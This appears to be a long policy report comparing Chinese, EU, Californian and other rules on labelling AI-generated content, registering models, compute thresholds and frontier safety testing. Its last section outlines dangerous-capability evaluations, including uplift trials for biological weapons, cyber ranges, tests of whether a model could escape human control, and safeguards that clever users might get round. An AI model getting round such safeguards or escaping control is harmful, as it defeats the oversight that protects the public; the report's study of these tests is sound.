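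The United Kingdom has no general duty to label AI-generated content. The Online Safety Act makes platforms deal with illegal material, including some deepfakes, but lawful AI-generated content needs no label. The British bill that Jin Bo cited was a private member's bill from the House of Lords, and Parliament never passed it. British companies that sell in the EU still have to follow Article 50 there, and Synthesia, a London firm that makes AI video, has signed the Code.

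### The designs side by side

The AI Act divides the labelling duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them for professional purposes. The Chinese and Californian rules place most duties on the company that offers the AI service. The table lists the main clauses.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Explicit label on content that could confuse or mislead the public | Deployers disclose deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Companies must offer users a "manifest" disclosure |
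| Hidden mark | Implicit label in the metadata of every file; watermark optional | Machine-readable mark on all output; the Code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | "Latent" disclosure in images, video and audio |
| What the hidden mark contains | AI status, provider's name or code, content number | AI status and time; system name optional | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier |
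| Text | Visible label; watermark not compulsory | Included, with exceptions | Excluded |
| Platforms | Must check for marks, label content and add their own metadata | No duty in the AI Act; labels are one option under the Digital Services Act | From 2027, must show users the origin data and not strip it |
| Individual users | Must declare AI content they publish | Exempt when acting privately | No duty |
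| Public detection tool | Not required | Required by the Code, normally free | Required, free |

China has the most specific rules for labels that people can see or hear. *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* (Bond and Ren, 2025) reports that the lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A spoken label must run at 120 to 160 words a minute. A company can instead use a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The EU has designed a free icon based on the letters "AI", but deployers may use an equivalent. They must show the label by the time a person first sees or hears the content.

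The trigger for a visible label also differs. Under the AI Act, a deepfake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic. Bond and Ren consider this narrower than China's test of public confusion, which also covers text. But an exception weakens China's rule. A company may supply a copy without the explicit label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the company keeps a log for at least six months.

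The EU asks for more hidden marking than China does. The CAC explains in an official Q&A, translated by Geopolitechs, that it left watermarks in media files and hidden marks in text optional because they were technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. China therefore requires only metadata, the hidden mark that is easiest to lose. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the EU Code's drafters judged no single technique good enough, so most content needs both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only one layer.

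China partly makes up for this by requiring much more of platforms. Inside Privacy (2025) sets out the three categories they must use. Content is "confirmed" as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, "possible" if only the user says so, and "suspected" if the platform finds other traces of AI generation. In each case the platform adds a visible label and its own metadata. A file that has lost its mark can therefore regain one if the platform detects that it is AI-generated.

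### Did China borrow from the West?

China adopted both layers in 2022, so the foreign laws that Jin Bo cited in 2025 came too late to explain its basic design. The AI Act became law in 2024. The Australian paper, the British bill and the COPIED Act, a US Senate bill that seems to be one of the two he named, all appeared in 2023 or 2024. The Commission had proposed the AI Act by 2022, but its proposal contained only the visible disclosure of deepfakes, which China already required for audio and video.

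The 2025 Measures also suggest domestic origins. Article 4 requires explicit labels in the cases covered by Article 17 of the 2022 rules, and Article 5 bases the implicit label on Article 16. Because these references are in the operative text, they are stronger evidence than Jin Bo's commentary. The main additions in 2025 were the platforms' three categories, the checks by app stores and the measurements for labels, none of which resembles anything in the AI Act. Foreign examples may have reassured Chinese officials that labels were respectable, or helped them with details, but China would probably have adopted a labelling rule without them.

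China and the US both saw proposals to label AI-generated content in mid-2019. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft data regulation that would have made companies mark automatically generated news and posts as synthetic. Two weeks later, in June, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill in the US Congress that would have required both a visible notice and an embedded digital watermark on deepfakes. The timing makes it very unlikely that one copied the other, and suggests that officials in both countries were reacting to the same technology. China issued its first labelling rule five months after Clarke's bill. Events within China had also added pressure, as the face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular at the end of August and caused a public outcry over privacy.

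Local scandals explain the 2025 Measures less well than the publicity around them implies, because the CAC published its draft in September 2024, before the two scandals that Geopolitechs recounts. Faked recordings of Lei Jun, head of the phone maker Xiaomi, spread during the October 2024 holiday, and an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025.

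### Did the West borrow from China?

China's labeling rules easily pass the timing test. China required visible labels before the Commission's proposal, and implicit labels before EU negotiators added machine-readable marks and before California wrote its law. The Chinese rules were public and widely translated, so Western officials could have read them.

The strongest resemblance is the two-layer design, but it is only weak evidence of borrowing. California's "manifest" and "latent" disclosures closely match China's "explicit" and "implicit" labels, and in both places the hidden layer contains the provider's name and a number identifying the content. However, a mark can only be perceptible or hidden, and a drafter who knows that visible labels are easy to crop will soon think of adding a hidden one. Suppose the probability that drafters would choose two layers is 0.9 if they had borrowed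 from China and 0.7 if they had not. The ratio is about 1.3, no stronger than the weak timing clue in the earlier example. There was also a Western precedent. In February 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, published guidelines that recommended both "direct" disclosure to viewers and "indirect" disclosure within the file.

Unusual wording shared between laws would be better evidence of borrowing, and two of the EU's own laws provide an example. The Digital Services Act covers material that falsely appears authentic and resembles "existing persons, objects, places or other entities or events", and the AI Act's definition of a deepfake is nearly identical. Two drafters are unlikely to have produced that list independently. The Chinese rules share no comparable passage with the European or Californian ones. Neither the EU nor California adopted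 China's oddest details, such as the Morse code rhythm for audio. The EU Code calls for a spoken disclaimer instead.

Souverain's account of the EU's drafting also names no Chinese source. It traces the idea of watermarking AI-generated text from a 2023 opinion by a French committee on digital ethics, through a G7 meeting in Japan, to the AI Act. This is one scholar's short account, and he was not investigating Chinese influence. Fábrega and colleagues left China out of their collection, although they call its policies impactful. Western drafters would also have had reasons not to say so if they had borrowed from China. Even so, after several years of public debate, no known memo, interview or borrowed phrase connects a Western labelling rule to a Chinese one. It is more likely that the governments developed their rules independently, with help from shared Western sources.

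The evidence that California borrowed from the EU is much stronger, at least for the start date. AB 853 moved the start of the state's law, SB 942, to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. The EU date followed from the Act's own schedule, under which most rules were to apply two years and a day after it entered into force on 1 August 2024. New California statutes normally start on 1 January, so the August date has no local explanation, which makes it the highest-ranking kind of clue. It shows that California's legislators had the European timetable in view, but not that they took the law's design from the EU, because SB 942 already contained that design before they changed the date.

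### C2PA as a common source

Some of the similarity between the EU and California probably comes from industry, since both wrote their rules around C2PA, a tool that large American companies had already built. The EU Code calls for metadata that is digitally signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a body that sets metadata standards for the news media, says that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description. California's second law requires platforms to look for origin data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and C2PA is the obvious candidate.

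China's standard does not follow C2PA. It prescribes its own metadata field, "AIGC", and identifies companies by their Chinese registration number, the unified social credit code. The CAC says the standard leaves spare fields for information about whether a label is intact, whereas C2PA is built around a signature. If all three designs had come from C2PA, the Chinese label should look more like it. China's 2019 rule also predates the C2PA coalition, which published its first specification only in January 2022, the same month the CAC released the draft of its Deep Synthesis Provisions.

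Companies that work in both systems might still carry features from one to the other. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files people downloaded. Article 6 of the Chinese Measures requires platforms to do this, and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, also runs Chinese platforms. But TikTok's membership of the Western scheme, C2PA, is enough to explain the practice. TikTok announced in May 2024, four months before the Chinese draft appeared, that it would attach C2PA data to its content.

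The different formats may affect whether platforms label a post. In the upload test, platforms labelled five of seven posts made with ByteDance's CapCut, which uses C2PA, but only one of seven made with Kling AI, a Chinese video and image generator whose metadata does not. These numbers are very small, however, and platforms labelled three of four posts made with HappyHorse, which also doesn't use C2PA. OpenAI's files carried both C2PA data and a watermark, yet TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them.

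### Ten months of Chinese enforcement

ocpl followed the 2025 Measures from September 2025 to June 2026 and found that companies complied in ways that suited their business. ByteDance provides three examples. Its Dramart service for short videos explains the law to users who choose output without a visible label. Its image generator Dreamina puts visible labels on free users' pictures and leaves them off for paying subscribers. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, adds no visible label by default, and Chinese users can reach it through a virtual private network.

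Platforms miss some unlabelled AI content. In February 2026 a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a social network. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, ocpl still found such videos on Rednote and WeChat. Platforms have also wrongly flagged human work, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that their work is not AI-generated.

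The problem is large. One CAC campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, not all of them AI-generated. Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the campaign removed about one item for every 8,000 videos uploaded in that period. Rednote reported more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. ocpl points out that Rednote has a commercial reason to act, since its appeal depends on contact between real people. A platform that earns money from traffic may be more tolerant.

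These figures count enforcement actions and don't show what share of AI content in China carries a label. The standard also sets no minimum accuracy for detection, so there is no official benchmark for judging the platforms. ocpl suggests that regulators may tolerate some evasion and use periodic campaigns to limit it.

### Measurements under EU law

Better data are available for Europe. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and some about AI. They examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a label from the platform's own system. The deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

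Even a random sample of 43 would leave a plausible range of roughly 20% to 47% for the true rate. These 43 were not random because they came from particular search terms, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, the true rate would have to be far higher than the measured one for the labelling to count as reliable.

The upload test gives a clearer result because the researchers knew that every file was AI-generated. Platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 original files carried a machine-readable mark. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. Earlier that year, the publication Indicator ran a test with fewer AI tools and found rates of 14% on Instagram, about a third on TikTok and about half on YouTube. The methods differ, but platforms seem to be improving.

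The test did not strictly measure compliance with the AI Act. It took place on 21 September, when providers of AI systems already on the market still had more than two months to add the required marks. Article 50 also puts no duty on the platforms, and it exempts people who post deepfakes for private, non-professional reasons. The Digital Services Act governs the platforms' duties to their users. It requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks but does not make labels compulsory.

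Platforms' own reports suggest that they usually prefer other methods to labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the statements that platforms must file in a public EU database when they restrict content. From September 2023 to April 2026, they filed about 153 million under the heading of synthetic media. About 130 million concerned removal, 19 million concerned demotion, which makes a post harder to find, and only 1.42 million (0.9%) concerned labels. Platforms may not report every label they add, so these figures are a poor guide to how often they label. The paper also cautions that a filing under this heading does not prove that a platform acted because the content was synthetic.

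For text, Article 50 has changed what AI companies do, but outsiders can hardly check the results. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to watermark all text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026, and that users cannot turn the watermark off. Google had watermarked text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), many users complained that the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse, but experts rejected this claim.

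Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's watermarking method, on which Anthropic based its own, using two openly available models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. In code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while the detector performed little better than chance. They could not run the same test on Claude or Gemini because neither company has released matching samples with and without the watermark.

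## Why do some governments register AI models while others refuse?

China's 2022 rules on synthetic media required labels and made companies file their algorithms with the country's internet regulator, the CAC. No Western government keeps a comparable register of AI services, though some make developers report on their largest models. People often call all of these duties "registration", although companies must do quite different things to meet them.

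A company gives notice when it tells the government that a model or service exists. It makes a disclosure when it publishes information that anyone can read. It needs permission if it cannot launch until an official agrees. One law can combine all three, and a notice requirement can become a permission requirement if a company must wait for officials to acknowledge its filing and they are free not to.

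### China's algorithm registry

The registry began with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. These algorithms decide what appears in a news feed or a list of trending topics. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that it could shape what many people think or move them to act together. Within ten working days after launch, the company enters its name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment report in an online system. The rules therefore required companies to notify the government of a service, but not to get approval before launching it.

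Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies submit. The CAC had published the first 30 filings that August, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, but they contained very little information. According to the entry for "hot search" on Weibo, a social network, the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". In the confidential part of the form, companies must also name every training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment.

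Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials could inspect the algorithms or their code, though some foreign observers had assumed they could. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received. At one reported meeting, ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the registry to synthetic media in January 2023. They cover companies that offer a service to users and companies that supply the technology behind it, so one model can appear in the registry twice. Baidu, for example, filed once for its consumer chatbot, ERNIE, and again for the version it sells to businesses.

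### A second filing for generative AI

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI seemed to extend the same registry again. They were also milder than the draft, which would have required all providers to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final version requires an assessment only for services with public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities (Library of Congress, 2023).

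In practice, the CAC created a second and much harder procedure alongside the first. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing": a generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate filing through the CAC's provincial office. The best account of how this works comes from a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The usual steps are these:

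1. The company files its algorithm in the older registry.
2. It tests its model and writes a security self-assessment. It submits this with its user agreement, its rules for the people who annotate training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that outside agencies do this testing for the CAC.
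4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The CAC adds the service to its published list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number to users.

The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents to Beijing. They also said the procedure kept changing.

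A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should test their models for the filing. It lists 31 types of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of every listed risk. The first group of risks includes incitement to subvert state power, separatism and false information, and the others range from discrimination to breaches of copyright and privacy. None specifically covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or humans losing control of a model.

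The standard also tests whether a chatbot answers harmless questions, so that a company can't pass simply by training it to refuse anything that touches on politics. The test uses a separate set of at least 500 questions, which must cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects.

Scholars disagree about whether China's registration process amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan took nearly the opposite view, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The evidence about test accounts and repeated rounds of adjustment supports Sheehan, at least for chatbots open to the public. Although a company cannot formally fail the process, it may never complete its registration.

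Nobody outside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) knows how often it blocks a model, because it publishes only completed filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed their filings. The CAC had not necessarily blocked the rest, since some developers may never have wanted to offer their models to the public. Academic institutions, for example, had built 60 of the 305.

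The number of completed filings has grown quickly, from 64 by December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 on 31 October 2026. New filings averaged about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025.

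An app that only connects to a model already on the list has the easier option of registering with the local CAC office, and 955 apps and features had done so by the same date. Full filings have also become faster in Beijing, where officials said in February that the average time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials credited one-to-one guidance for companies, but lighter scrutiny would also have shortened the process.

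### What Western governments ask for

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. One requires providers to enter "high-risk" systems in an EU database, most of which will be open to the public. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, such as hiring, education, policing or running critical infrastructure. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the database as mainly a contact directory, because the Act's safety requirements are elsewhere. The digital omnibus has postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

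The other duty concerns general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. A developer can release a model without waiting for approval, although the Commission can later demand information or restrict the model.

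The American requirement was closer to a private report. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results, and about who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No model had crossed the main threshold by September 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues. The department had not finalised a rule making the reports quarterly when Donald Trump revoked the order.

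California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. It has been in force since January 2026 and also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Those above the revenue threshold must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

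New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This makes the law the closest thing in the West to a register of frontier AI companies, though it does not list each model.

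Britain registers algorithms that the government itself uses. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Das and Guha compared registers of this type across countries. A private company that releases a frontier model in Britain has no general duty to tell the government about it.

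| | Trigger | Who receives the information | Timing | Must officials approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm registry | Influence on the public | CAC; short public summary | Up to ten working days after launch | No |
| China, generative AI filing | Influence on the public | CAC; public list of completed filings | Before launch | In practice, yes |
| EU, high-risk database | Intended use | Mostly public | Before sale or use | No |
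| EU, systemic-risk notice | 10^25 FLOP or designation | European Commission | Within two weeks | No |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | During development | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public; state receives incident reports | At release and after incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Public and a state office | From January 2027 | No |
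| UK, transparency records | Use by government | Public | Once a tool is in use or public testing | No |

### Did advocates of a Western registry look to China?

Some Western experts have asked for much more than this. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed that every country should register models near or slightly above the capability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for customers as well as developers. Hadfield and her colleagues expected honest companies to register, which would let the government look harder at those that did not.

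They presented this as simple registration, but the penalties would have let officials withdraw permission they had never formally granted. A developer that filed deceptive information would lose its registration, and its customers would then have to stop using the model.

Hadfield and colleagues did not mention China's registry. They cited as precedents the registration of companies, securities brokers, nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The only foreign AI rule they discussed was a draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have put details of foundation models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database. They objected that some commercial information should stay confidential. The final Act replaced that requirement with the notice to the Commission.

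At least one of them had probably heard of the Chinese system. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal on 12 July 2023. Carnegie had published Sheehan and Du's study of the registry seven months earlier. Two days before the proposal, it published Sheehan's longer paper, which described the registry as a tool that regulators could reuse. The authors could easily have borrowed from the Chinese system, but neither that opportunity nor their silence about it is strong evidence of whether they did.

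The proposal had a threshold based on size and capability, kept the filings secret and punished customers, and none of these features came from the Chinese rules. The two have in common only a list of products and a form to fill in, which dozens of industries also use.

A year later, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea further, working with Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Unlike the earlier version, theirs mentioned China, in a neutral paragraph between New York City's register of government algorithms and the EU database. They wrote that the Chinese registry was designed mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. They judged that all the existing systems could be a foundation but gave governments too little information about what frontier models can do. They examined at length only Western regulators of food and drugs, chemicals and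 nuclear materials.

One summary of the Chinese system gives the ten-day deadline from the published rules but leaves out the testing before launch, which Bit Wise's lawyers described at about the same time. A government that relied on such a summary would risk what Dolowitz and Marsh call uninformed transfer.

### How the compute threshold spread

The compute threshold has a clearer history of borrowing. For a standard training run, developers estimate the amount of computation as

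C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training uses about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The company's total is more than three times the EU's threshold, so it must notify the Commission, but only 36% of California's, so SB 53 does not apply. If the company later used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. SB 53 would then cover the model, because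 California counts later training.

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at exactly 10^25 or 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues supported thresholds based on compute, model size and training data because tests of dangerous capabilities were not yet good enough to decide which models a law should cover. Compute is also fairly easy to estimate before training starts. But better methods allow developers to get the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

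In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them from leading AI companies, used 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, before any government had adopted that number. Biden's order used the same number that October. Officials may have taken it from the paper, or they may have chosen it because it was the first round number above the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

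California clearly borrowed from the order, since its law and the order both use the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The phrase also appeared in SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. California kept the federal definition after the federal government abandoned it. New York originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, then dropped the cost test in the amendments that brought its law into line with California's.

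The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. They could have taken the general idea from Washington, but the timing is weak evidence of that because experts had been discussing compute thresholds with officials on both sides of the Atlantic for months. They did not copy the number. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the European threshold covered a model already on the market, while the American one was set for the next generation. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

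South Korea chose the American compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the implementing decree applies special safety duties to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Act also has a category of "high-impact" AI, based on uses such as health care and hiring, that looks much more like the EU's high-risk list. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this mix of borrowed policies "combination". The American threshold, which is higher than the EU's, also suited Korean companies, whose models were far smaller than those of leading American companies.

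Researchers have begun to use the threshold as a definition too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used the SB 53 threshold to decide which places have a frontier developer. They counted France and Canada as "middle powers" because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below it on estimated compute.

China's filing rules have no compute threshold, but American rules apply one to Chinese companies. Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has banned Americans from investing in Chinese firms that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US government had earlier used the same kind of threshold to decide which American companies had to report their safety tests.

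### Why the governments chose differently

China's concern with public influence came from its own politics. Sheehan traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what each person read. The Communist Party saw this as a threat to its ability to set the agenda of public debate. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments for internet services, which predates the AI rules. Filing was also familiar, since ordinary Chinese websites have had to file with the authorities for two decades. Because both the trigger and the procedure had local sources, foreign influence explains little about the AI rules.

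The choice of agency also mattered. Sheehan calls online content control the core competency of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An agency that polices what people read will ask how many people a chatbot reaches and what it tells them, and the amount of computation used to train the chatbot is a poor guide to either.

China also has more companies to keep track of. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on the website Hugging Face since the start of 2025. Fifteen were Chinese and four were American. The count leaves out companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that keep their largest models private, but there are few of those. American officials don't need a national register to find out who is building frontier models. Jernite and colleagues add that the federal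 government already has influence over these companies as a customer, and that it relies on lawsuits to deal with harm after it occurs.

American opponents of registration do not deny that it would give the government useful information, but they worry about leaks of trade secrets, the cost to smaller firms and, above all, what the government would do next. McKernon and colleagues wrote that their registry was not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and advised against combining it with licences. But they also listed licences, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches among the policies it could make possible. China's experience gives the opponents some support, because the CAC turned a simple filing into something close to a licence without changing the basic wording of the rule. American courts and legislators would make it harder for an American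 agency to do the same, but not impossible.

Trump's White House objected that Biden's order had imposed unnecessary government control over AI development. In December 2025 Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Both supporters and opponents of regulation have cited competition with China. Sheehan recounts that in 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called China's AI rules a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules. Schumer was using China's example to argue for some kind of American regulation, but he did not propose adopting the content of China's rules.

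Britain's hesitation has more to do with the United States. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the competition that Simmons and colleagues describe, but here it works against the spread of a policy.

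The trigger for registration determines which risks a government learns about. A small chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A company that offers it to the Chinese public must still file it and let officials test it. China's interim measures do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, however large. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and use it to write code or design experiments without making a generative AI filing. A large developer in California that did the same would have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks.

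## How did safety testing of the most capable models spread?

Officials can learn from a register that a model exists, but not what it can do. Chinese officials also question chatbots before launch, mainly to check what they will say. Since 2023, American AI companies and then Western governments have developed tests for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people or allow a model to escape human control. A few Chinese organisations have taken up these tests. The evidence of borrowing is better than for labels or registers because some of the Chinese documents cite their Western sources.

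### From a test result to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The simplest kind is a list of expert questions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model attacks step by step. In an uplift trial, researchers give people a dangerous task and compare those who have the model's help with those who have only the internet.

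These tests measure what a model can do, whereas China's content tests measure how it behaves, by checking whether safeguards such as filters and trained refusals work. Testers measuring ability often switch the safeguards off, since someone who steals the model or a clever user might get round them. A low score on an ability test is only weak reassurance, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better prompts or software tools.

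AI companies use safety frameworks to decide how to act on test results. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as policies for keeping the risks of frontier systems at an acceptable level. A company sets a threshold in advance and decides how it will respond if a model reaches it, for example by strengthening security, limiting who can use the model or stopping development.

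Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to make such a decision in May 2025. Its threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

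Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it did not conclude that the model had. Under its framework, that uncertainty was reason enough to act. It released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had raised the average score only to 42%, and Anthropic released it the same day without the extra measures. Anthropic had chosen the threshold, run the trial and interpreted the result itself. Each average had a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, so another company could have interpreted the same numbers differently.

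### Companies wrote the first frameworks

The idea came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023 and the first pilot to that September. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) names Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the earliest examples.

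Britain took up the idea within weeks. Before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a paper on good practice. The first practice in the paper was "responsible capability scaling", a name so close to that of Anthropic's policy that the government probably borrowed the idea from the company.

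China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for safety testing of frontier models. But China was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed with companies, on the second day of the summit, that states should help test new models before and after release.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) of Beijing. Four more companies joined later, including China's MiniMax and 01.AI. The signers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, but the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

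The EU gave company frameworks some legal weight in July 2025, when the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the AI Act requires developers to evaluate. A developer that signs must write a framework and assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act's mandatory duties. METR has published a sample framework for companies that follow the code, available in Chinese as well as English and French.

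American states followed a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, none of them Chinese: six state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find.

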